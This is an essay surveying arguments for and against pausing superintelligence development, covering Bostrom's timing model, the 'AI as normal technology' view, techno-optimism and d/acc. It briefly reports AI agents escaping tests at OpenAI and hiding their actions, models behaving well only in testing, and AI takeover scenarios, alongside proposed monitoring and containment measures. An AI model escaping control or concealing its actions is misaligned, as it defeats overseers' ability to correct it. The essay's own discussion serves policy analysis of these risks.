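The table gives some of Bostrom's own results, with his 2.5% mortality.

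| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

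The wait is usually longest when safety research is fairly slow. Fast research soon makes the launch safe enough, and when research is very slow, waiting saves too few people to make up for those who die in the meantime.

Bostrom's model can also support a very long halt. If the starting risk is 99% and research reduces it by only 1% a year, the best delay is 35.5 years, which is close to what MIRI wants. So much of his disagreement with MIRI is about how likely catastrophe is and how quickly research can reduce that risk.

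Even a well-timed launch would be very dangerous. In a later version of the model, Bostrom assumes that people care less about distant years and that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone would still be about 21%.

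### When people discount the future, or count those not yet born

A discount rate makes later years count for less. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching superintelligence now beats never launching it therefore falls from 97% to about 44%. At a starting risk of 50%, with research cutting it by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. However, if life after superintelligence would be much better than life today, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because people who discount later years want the better life sooner.

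If future generations count, the deaths of people alive today matter much less to the timing, because extinction would prevent all future births and a delay would not. The main danger of waiting is then that something else destroys civilisation first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year (an invented figure), a 20% risk from AI has to fall by only 0.08 percentage points a year to make waiting worthwhile. If the AI risk falls each year by 10% of its remaining level, the best delay is about 29 years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays can be best on this view.

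*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that counting the far future favours delay. It argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, that would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but intelligence from Earth could still spread across the universe. This supports speed only if the AI systems' existence would be worth something. Someone who wants humanity to continue, or who doubts that machines can have good lives, has no reason to accept the argument.

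If safety research stalls, waiting won't make a launch safer, so Bostrom's model leaves only a choice between launching now and never launching. A pause may also add danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of making AI more capable, which a pause stops, from the danger of existing systems, which continues during the pause. If research reduces this continuing danger by 5% a month, a 12-month pause adds as much exposure as nine months at the original level. What people learn during the pause can also make later development safer, which may be worth far more than the reduced exposure. If research achieves nothing, the pause adds the full 12 months of exposure and brings no later benefit.

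That assumes the pause itself does not affect the research. If companies moved people and computing power from capabilities to safety, they might restart stalled research, so slow progress during a race does not prove that a pause would be wasted.

### Preferences and consent

Olle Häggström mainly objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out too much of what people care about. People may value future generations for their own sake. They may also refuse to bet everyone's life on a chance of living to 1,000, even if the bet raises their life expectancy. Häggström would want consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom does not mention consent.

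One commenter on the forum version similarly objects that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replies that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but whoever makes this decision for eight billion people still needs some way of asking them, even if the average outcome is favourable.

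Another commenter thinks the same reasoning implies that earlier generations should have gambled everything on a remote chance of immortality. This is a strong objection to the simplest version of the model, which would accept a 3% chance of success, though versions with discounting accept less risk. Others in the discussion defend counting mainly people alive today, since people show little concern for the distant future in their spending and politics. That may be true, but people who rarely think about later generations might still object strongly to preventing them from ever existing.

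### Whether a cure for cancer justifies the speed

Emma Pierson, an AI professor, has more to gain from fast medical progress than most people. She writes in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* that she carries a mutation that makes several cancers much more likely. One in four women with it get breast cancer by age 40. At 35, she has had her ovaries removed. She still hopes for delays, even though Amodei, her former mentor, has predicted that powerful AI could compress a century of science into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95%.

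One of her reasons is that she doubts a cure would come soon. AI does best in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, where a computer can try things freely and immediately see whether they work. Cancer research depends on biological experiments and clinical trials, which take time no matter how clever the researcher is. She also thinks scientists have barely begun to use the AI systems they already have. The physician Emilia Javorsky goes further in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, arguing that companies use a false promise of a cure to justify a dangerous race.

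Even if trials took ten years after a launch, launching a year later would still bring the cure a year later. Pierson's argument is stronger if trials and data are the bottleneck, because scientists could work on them during the delay. Suppose a year's delay in superintelligence held up cures by only three months. With a 20% risk and 1% mortality, the risk would then have to fall by only about 0.2 percentage points a year to justify the delay, instead of 0.8.

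Her other reason, which holds however fast medicine moves, is that she thinks institutions are not ready for the other effects of stronger AI. She would welcome it if a cure were the only result. Her example is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The company feared that people would use it to make biological weapons, so it blocked most basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker predecessors. Within days the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. So a lack of safety can also delay medical benefits, and Bostrom's model does not account for that delay.

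Bostrom agrees that better medicine without superintelligence would change his answer. If we became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than during a ten-year wait at today's rates. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough, though he thinks it more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. Anyone who is concerned about these deaths but also fears launching superintelligence therefore has a good reason to spend heavily on ageing research now.

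### Compute overhang

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. It might push work into military projects or less careful countries, lead to a harsh system of control, or, if nothing bad happened, discredit the people who had warned of danger. Another risk is compute overhang. If companies stop training stronger models but keep buying chips and improving their methods, they will be able to make a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

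Suppose that each year the world's stock of AI chips doubles and training methods become three times as efficient. After a two-year pause, developers could train as if they had 36 times as much computing power as before (2 × 2 × 3 × 3). The harm comes from the size of this jump, because without a pause they would have reached the same level in smaller steps, with a chance to find each model's faults before building the next.

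The size of the jump also depends on what the pause covers. If governments froze the number of chips, the jump in this example would be ninefold, and if they froze research too, there would be no jump. They could also make developers resume in stages. Overhang is a good argument against a pause like the one proposed in 2023, which would have stopped only the largest training runs and let companies resume as fast as they liked. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research and could limit new chips, so overhang is a weaker argument against it, provided inspectors could enforce those rules.

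### An investment collapse

A nearly opposite worry is that a pause would leave nobody willing to restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on growing investment and on Moore's law, the tendency of chips to improve at a steady rate. Investment, in turn, depends on momentum and market sentiment. If a pause scared investors away, only Moore's law would be left to drive progress, and superintelligence might never come. wolajacy considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

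The first part of this is plausible. AI companies spend huge sums in the hope of better models, and a long ban on building them would make it harder to raise more money. But the data centres, published methods and existing models would remain. Companies could keep selling those models, and investors would have reason to return if stronger AI still looked profitable and legal. Anthropic's share price rose after it announced its six-week delay, but that is weak evidence of how investors would react to a ban lasting years.

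A collapse would also reduce the overhang, because companies without investors would buy fewer chips and do less research. Critics of a pause can reasonably fear either outcome, but they shouldn't count both in full. A slow recovery might even suit someone who thinks alignment will take decades.

A pause could become permanent for political reasons too. Bostrom points out that the people who decide when to launch will mostly be neither very old nor very ill, so it may suit them to wait. Decades later, others in the same position may decide the same thing. If the expected benefits are as large as he thinks, a pause should have a review date or a condition that people can meet, neither of which is in the MIRI draft text.

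### Other dangers during a pause

While superintelligence is delayed, people must face pandemics, wars and other new technologies without its help. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that delay tends to lower the total risk of extinction if AI is more dangerous than all other threats combined, and to raise it if those other threats, such as synthetic biology, are more dangerous than AI.

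If AI poses a 20% risk and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by two percentage points. Under the simplified formula, if future generations count, other dangers would cancel this gain only if they had about a 2.5% chance of destroying civilisation each year, or 22% over a decade. That seems far too high for natural disasters or nuclear war. It is more conceivable if existing AI helps people make biological weapons, and that AI would remain available during a pause in training. When safety research is slow, much smaller dangers would make waiting a mistake.

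### Pausing now or near human-level AI

Bostrom thinks a pause would be most valuable after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas) exists but before companies scale it up or release it widely. Like Amodei, he expects safety research to go faster when researchers have more advanced models to study, and he adds that AGI could help with the research.

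In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, and 5% a year after that. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. If it would carry a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If near-human AI also made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause in the 20% case would fall to less than four months.

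Many of Bostrom's best pauses end exactly when he assumes that a fast period of research will end, so their precise lengths aren't very informative. His general point that researchers learn more from the real system is easier to accept. It leads him to the uncomfortable conclusion that, in the 20% case, people who could reach AGI immediately instead of in five years should do so and launch it 1.3 years later.

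Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead for such a pause, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that leads are now only a few months. At a 50% starting risk, the pause he calculates is longer than even the leading country's 12-month lead in Gan's model. A pause that long would probably need an agreement between rivals, possibly between countries, which would take time to prepare.

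Others think the labs should stop sooner. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he wants the labs to pause further progress in algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and research secrets. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if the labs go as fast as they can.

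Christiano's argument about theft is a serious problem for anyone who wants to wait before pausing. If China could steal the strongest model while AI was rapidly improving itself, an American lab that saw its own models going wrong could no longer risk slowing down. The late pause that Bostrom recommends would then be impossible when it was most valuable. Better security now would help keep that pause possible.

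Part of the dispute is about how far along AI development already is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an explosion of AI progress will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, the other debater, puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. A pause now would fall close to Bostrom's late stage if Kokotajlo is right, but it could use up political support a decade too early if Erdil is right.

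People also disagree about whether the public is ready for a pause. A line at the top of Patel's page reads, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A later pause might have more support because the dangers would be plainer. Bostrom warns that people who thought an early pause pointless would be less willing to pause again. But after the agents' escape at OpenAI this summer, a pause would be much easier to explain now than it would have been in 2023. Waiting for a clearer warning is also risky if AI improves faster than governments can respond.

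Better security and ways for rivals to check on each other are useful on either timetable. The case for stopping now is strongest if AGI is a year or two away, or if the labs can't do that work properly while they are racing.

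## The view that AI is a normal technology

Bostrom's calculation depends on the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think nobody has a sound way to estimate it. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. There are no similar past events and no precise model for an AI catastrophe, so estimates vary widely.

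Narayanan and Kapoor had told the signatories of the 2023 letter that they were worrying about the wrong risks. In April 2025, they set out a full alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed most of life over decades while people stayed in charge. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) later explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect nearly all of AI's benefits and harms to come from how people use it, so they think a limit on developing it is aimed at the wrong stage.

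### From a new method to its effects

Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, such as a code editor that can write programs. People start using the product and only later rearrange their work around it. In Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, early users of the code editor make simple apps, and eventually software is tailored to each person.

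Safety concerns slow the development and use of AI wherever mistakes can do serious harm. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a warning would have been useful only before then. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because they could not safely learn by trial and error on the road.

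Organisations are also slow to adapt to new technology. After Edison opened his first central power station, it took nearly 40 years for electricity to show up clearly in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised people.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that people got about 25% more done in the hours when they used AI, but those hours were so few that the effect on the whole economy was small.

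This account is persuasive about jobs and economic growth. But a new model can have large effects before ordinary organisations adopt it. Criminals can use it immediately, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in 2026. AI companies can also use it to develop the next model, which is why recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for the normal-technology view.

### Why they care about power more than intelligence

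Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" confuses people because intelligence is hard to define and nobody can measure it on a single scale. They prefer to focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another such tool, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who also have AI.

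People who fear superintelligence generally assume that a capable enough AI will get power, so they work on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on keeping it from getting power. They suggest methods engineers already use, such as giving a program access only to what its task needs, monitoring it, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking.

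They also expect dangerous systems to fail early. If a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, in their view its developers would withdraw it for repairs long before anyone let it run a factory. They treat the risk that a model behaves well only during testing as an engineering problem, which other AI systems could help detect. Their view is much too reassuring if, as Kokotajlo fears, a clever model would hide its faults.

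In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction already looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said beforehand that donations were a poor test because people often give willingly. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with their view that people can already persuade almost as well as is possible.

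### Resilience instead of limits on who may build AI

If the harm happens where people use AI, most of the defences should go there too. A model that helps write a persuasive email does not have the information to distinguish advertising from fraud. Mail filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build it, export controls on chips and bans on models that anyone can download. They expect enforcement to become harsher as training gets cheaper and more people can do it. Such policies would also leave a few companies in control of AI, and only their researchers could study the strongest models closely enough to make them safer.

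They also object that safety would depend on a single barrier. If someone stole a model's weights, or an alignment method failed, society might have no other defenses ready. Using the same few models everywhere would increase the danger. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could similarly affect every product built on it.

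Their alternative is resilience. The table lists measures from the 2025 essay and the Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

| Threat | Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government offices | Find weaknesses before attackers do |
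| Cyberattack | Pay security experts who report flaws, and not only in technology companies' products | Get skilled people to check neglected systems |
| Cyberattack | Improve mail filters, browsers, operating systems and the speed of repairs | Block attacks whether or not AI helped |
| Biological attack | Screen orders for synthetic biology products and track access to dangerous materials | Keep attackers from getting what they need |
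| Biological attack | Use AI to assess new compounds | Spot the risky ones early |
| Biological attack | Ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help | Find gaps in the other safeguards |

The biological measures are based on the assumption that making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Officials can control materials and equipment but have less control over skill, so these defences would be weaker if AI became good at coaching beginners through laboratory work.

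Kapoor and Narayanan rely partly on history in their argument about cyberattacks. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have long been far better than unaided people at finding certain flaws. Anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems. The early internet is a much less reassuring example, since at one point a 15-year-old could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default either.

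Some of their proposals conflict with the aim of containing a superintelligence. They cautiously recommend letting people download strong models, which gives defenders better tools and prevents a few companies from controlling AI. They say governments should be ready to change course, but no government could withdraw a dangerous model once people had copied its weights. Most of their other measures, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful whichever side is right about AI.

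### When restrictions become extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) discusses whether AI belongs with electricity, the car and the internet. They say he agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly, but disagrees with them about safety. He thinks governments may be justified in stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous, because AI develops abilities that even its makers don't foresee.

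Kapoor and Narayanan call a policy extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who would not be the ones to cause them, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A policy with more of these features needs a stronger justification. Amodei's proposed law has the first two but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it. MIRI's treaty would also need ordinary approval, but its ban on publishing some research would restrict people who have done no harm much more than Amodei's law would.

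They compare such policies to American controls on encryption in the 1990s. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages, so they restricted exports and wanted guaranteed access for the government. Courts and later governments undid most of these policies, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case is a good example of a government underestimating a technology's benefits. But nobody thought encryption might escape its users' control, so the comparison is of little help in judging Yudkowsky's fear.

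They also argue that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They overlook advanced chips, the bottleneck that MIRI's inspectors would use. However, controlling chips would not restrict models that people can already download.

### Businesses have been slow to profit from AI

Surveys from 2026 mostly support their expectations about adoption. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit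 had stayed at 37%.

The figures on daily use and profit support Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than the share of businesses using AI does. AI reached a quarter of businesses within about four years of ChatGPT's release, which is not obviously slow. But if those businesses had already reorganised around AI, more of them should be seeing an effect on their profits.

Software is a useful test because programmers adopted AI early. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan says many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He thinks it is unclear whether the products have become much better for users.

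He and his colleagues are also wary of impressive demonstrations. In May, Google said a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $917. A post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, notes that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google did not release the code. But the post also says that such experiments add to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

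### AI abilities have improved faster than they expected

AI made enormous progress in mathematics in 2026. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. This fits the 2025 essay's prediction of fast progress where a computer can easily try things and learn from the results. A computer can check every step of a proof, but it cannot quickly check a new way of running a hospital. The essay also predicted that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks, and that prediction looks weaker now.

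The gains in AI's cyber ability fit this view less well, because attackers can use them immediately. In December, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's newest models on its hardest simulated company network. With their safeguards off and nobody defending the network, the models broke in unaided in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. A real company would have people watching for intruders, but many schools and small hospitals have few.

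In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss incidents such as the escape of agents from tests at OpenAI. They agree with security experts that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the most prominent attack. But they think the problem remains unsolved, because more capable agents will need better controls. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they would put extra money into controlling agents before putting it into aligning them.

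They also acknowledge that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They say they also underestimated how uneven AI progress would be, so the speed of improvement in fields such as cybersecurity surprised them.

The second admission matters most for their policy, because in 2025 they expected market forces, with some help from regulators, to reward careful companies. Their main example was self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and succeeded while Cruise and Uber were less careful and fell behind. If the leading AI companies neglected even simple precautions, the market was not doing enough to reward care.

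Kapoor and Narayanan still think events support their view that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and people discovered them before they could do serious harm. That is encouraging, but the known incidents would not include an agent that hid its actions well, so the fact that every known agent hid them badly is weaker evidence than it seems.

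### Recursive self-improvement

In a July 2026 talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the whole framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it.

He gives his reasons in the September post, written after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI was doing. If people understand a task well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI, but they still have to do the vaguer work between tasks, such as deciding what is worth trying. That limits how fast research can go. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

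Research could speed up greatly even if people remained a bottleneck. If people did a tenth of the work at their present speed and AI did the rest instantly, research would go ten times as fast. People would still be involved, but they might not have time to understand what they were approving.

Some evidence suggests that research is already speeding up. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved as much in the last year as they previously would have in two. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress, instead of two, without that help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, reports that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own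 definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

METR's estimate is based on benchmark scores, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a poor guide to how useful a model is. GPT-4 reportedly beat about 90% of people on a bar exam but could not replace 90% of lawyers. This is a good argument against predicting sudden unemployment from test scores. It is less reassuring about AI research, because designing a better model is largely coding and running experiments, which these systems already do well.

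Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates AI's direction from the speed and scale of the change, which helps show how much disagreement remains. Narayanan now accepts that AI will do more and more AI research, but he denies that this will suddenly produce something far beyond human control. He thinks the outside world will limit what recursive self-improvement can do, even if companies fully achieve it.

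*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, argues that gradual effects would not make AI a normal technology, because something can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. The post nevertheless suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because slowing down would be worst if rivals kept improving their weapons while our defences stood still.

### Whether resilience needs a slower frontier

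The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that resilience takes time. Hardening a whole country's computers is a very large part of the "risk prevention" that Amodei wants to gain time for. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that in December several American agencies, together with Amazon, Google, OpenAI and others, urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. They were responding to recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The new encryption has to reach an enormous number of separate systems, many of whose owners have no security staff.

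Suppose that each new frontier model can find a new set of weaknesses, that a downloadable model matches it four months later, and that a hospital needs 12 months to fix each set. If the hospital starts work when the frontier model comes out, attackers can use the downloadable one for eight months before the fixes are finished. If a new frontier model arrives every six months and the hospital can handle only one set at a time, this exposed period grows to 14 months for the second model and 20 for the third. If new models come once a year, it stays at eight months.

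In this example (the numbers are invented), slowing frontier AI development stops the hospital from falling further behind but doesn't make it safe. To be safe, the hospital would have to finish its repairs within four months. Better AI could help it do that, which is the strongest argument against including defensive work in a slowdown.

Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept the reply. In May they wrote that holding back advanced systems might help in the short run, and that government tests before release could give defenders more time to prepare. But they think even strict limits would gain "a few months" at most, because others can match the leading models quickly. They would treat such a short delay as a reason to start work on defences immediately.

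By September they had adopted some of Amodei's language. They wrote that standards for how AI companies are organised should be a key way to "pace the frontier" and end the habit of moving fast and breaking things. A company would have to show that it used proper controls, which might slow it down, but the standards would not limit what it could build. Narayanan would also regulate research in which AI improves itself without human involvement, which he considers better than limiting computing power. They still oppose limits on who may develop AI.

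How much time a slowdown would give defenders depends on why the followers are close behind. If the followers could make the same discoveries alone, slowing the leaders would gain only the few months Kapoor and Narayanan expect. If the AI Futures Project is right that Chinese companies largely depend on American models, defenders could gain considerably more time.

Time alone would not fix the hospital's computers, however. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the lack of progress on a federal government that struggles to pass laws, fund programmes and get its agencies to work together. They think officials find it easier to restrict a few AI companies than to improve thousands of schools, hospitals and local offices. A government that wanted to use a slowdown to build resilience would have to fund those improvements, which it could start doing now.

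## Techno-optimism, defensive acceleration and AI that assists workers

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limits on building AI partly because they expect AI to change society slowly. Other opponents of such limits want technology to change society much faster, at least in some directions, but disagree about which technologies to speed up. One of them would accept a worldwide pause in an emergency.

### Andreessen's manifesto

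Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on the firm's website in October 2023, seven months after the pause letter. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented "is a form of murder", as 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* reports. The enemies he lists are ideas, including existential risk, the precautionary principle, tech ethics and risk management.

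Andreessen thinks free markets are the best way to support technology. He believes markets and innovation form a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward forever (Fortune, 2023). On this view, a pause would let a few officials and campaigners interrupt the process that lifts people out of poverty.

With the manifesto, Andreessen became a famous backer of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose followers want AI to advance as fast as possible and call their opponents "decels". He put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. An early statement of the movement's ideas, *Notes on e/acc Principles and Tenets* (2022), presents growth as a consequence of thermodynamics. It tells readers that they cannot stop the acceleration and might as well embrace it.

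Andreessen is right that delay can kill people, as the long ban on strep A vaccine trials shows. But he doesn't count the lives that would be lost if a launch went wrong. Bostrom takes deaths from delay just as seriously, and he subtracts those lives. If holding back a technology that would save people is murder, rushing out one that kills them must be at least as bad. The murder accusation would also apply to an investor who delays a cure by funding a photo-sharing app instead of a malaria drug, and hardly anyone would call that investor a murderer.

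Not everyone who resists a technology objects to technology itself. Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, told 404 Media that the Luddites were protesting the use of machines to force them into factories and push down their wages. He thinks critics of today's technology companies similarly want more say in how technology affects their lives. A pause is a crude way to get that, but in a market, people with money to invest have the most say.

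### Whether anyone can steer technology

The two accelerationist claims are hard to reconcile. If nobody can slow AI down, no regulator can cause the deaths that Andreessen attributes to a slowdown.

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, makes a more careful argument from inevitability. In a post quoted in Drago's *Technocalvinism*, its staff wrote that civilisations develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for over 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. Mechanize concedes that people can restrict nuclear power, because coal and gas do the same job. But it argues that nobody will give up a technology with a large and irreplaceable advantage, such as AI that can do whole jobs alone. It says the only real choice is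 whether to hasten such AI or wait for someone else to build it.

Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, replied in a guest post for the Cosmos Institute. He first argues that societies converge much less than Mechanize thinks. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals, which doesn't explain why the Aztecs had no wheelbarrows. The Romans made a very durable concrete, and the knowledge of how to make it was lost for nearly two thousand years.

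His second answer is that people have changed the order in which technologies arrive. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal, and it now can. The American government paid for the moon landing long before any market would have. Drago also includes modern AI, because Google published the design of the transformer when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return.

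Drago's examples show that people can speed up or delay a technology by years or decades, but not that they can forgo it permanently. People burned coal for more than a century before renewable energy arrived. The Aztecs are a discouraging model for anyone who hopes to forgo a powerful technology, because the Spanish conquered them. Still, most proposals to slow AI only require that people can change the timing, and Mechanize, which treats speed as a choice, partly admits that they can.

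Drago proposes building tools that keep people competitive with fully automated systems. He expects a large market for them, because workers threatened by automation will pay to stay employed. He also thinks talented researchers can redirect the field by choosing what to work on, because they are so scarce that Meta offered one a billion dollars and was turned down. But researchers have less influence now that AI does a growing share of AI research, and the market depends on workers still having wages to spend. He therefore thinks people should build the tools soon.

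### Buterin's defensive acceleration

A month after the manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He agreed that technology has been enormously good for people and that people lose a lot when it is delayed, but disagreed that faster development is better for every technology. He proposed "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

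Some of his examples come from medicine. Better air filters and far-ultraviolet lamps, which may kill germs in occupied rooms, would make any airborne disease harder to spread, including an engineered one. Other examples concern information. On the social network X, a system called Community Notes lets users, not an editor, decide which corrections appear on posts. It attaches a correction only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

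Buterin gives a political reason for preferring defence. Small communities can look after themselves where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, but where attack is easy people need a strong ruler to protect them, and the ruler may be worse than the danger. He is therefore wary of plans to put one careful organisation in charge of AI. He ran nine informal Twitter polls that offered a choice between a ten-year delay to advanced AI and a monopoly by a single group, and the majority chose the delay every time. His followers are not a fair sample of the public, but one would expect them to like technology.

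From this point of view, an ordinary pause may slow the tools that defend people along with the ones that threaten them, and it gives a great deal of power to whoever runs it. The effect on defensive tools depends on how the pause works. A limit on training frontier models would not stop anyone from installing air filters, but it would delay a stronger model that could find weaknesses in a hospital's computers before criminals did.

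It is also often hard to predict which technologies will favour defence. A program that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. A better understanding of viruses helps people design both vaccines and weapons. Air filters and secure operating systems clearly favour defence, and d/acc is good advice there whatever one thinks about pausing. It gives much less guidance on general-purpose AI, which can be used for nearly all of these purposes.

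### An emergency cut in computing power

In *d/acc: One Year Later* (January 2025), Buterin asked what to do if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, before the defences are ready. He would first try liability, and suggested applying it not only to the users, deployers and developers of an AI system but also to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. This would give owners a strong reason to make their computers hard to hijack.

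If liability looked too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Each piece of industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a secure chip that lets it keep running only if three international bodies all sign a permission every week. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not show the favouritism he fears by shutting down one country's machines and leaving another's running. The design would also mean that nobody had to judge which training runs were dangerous.

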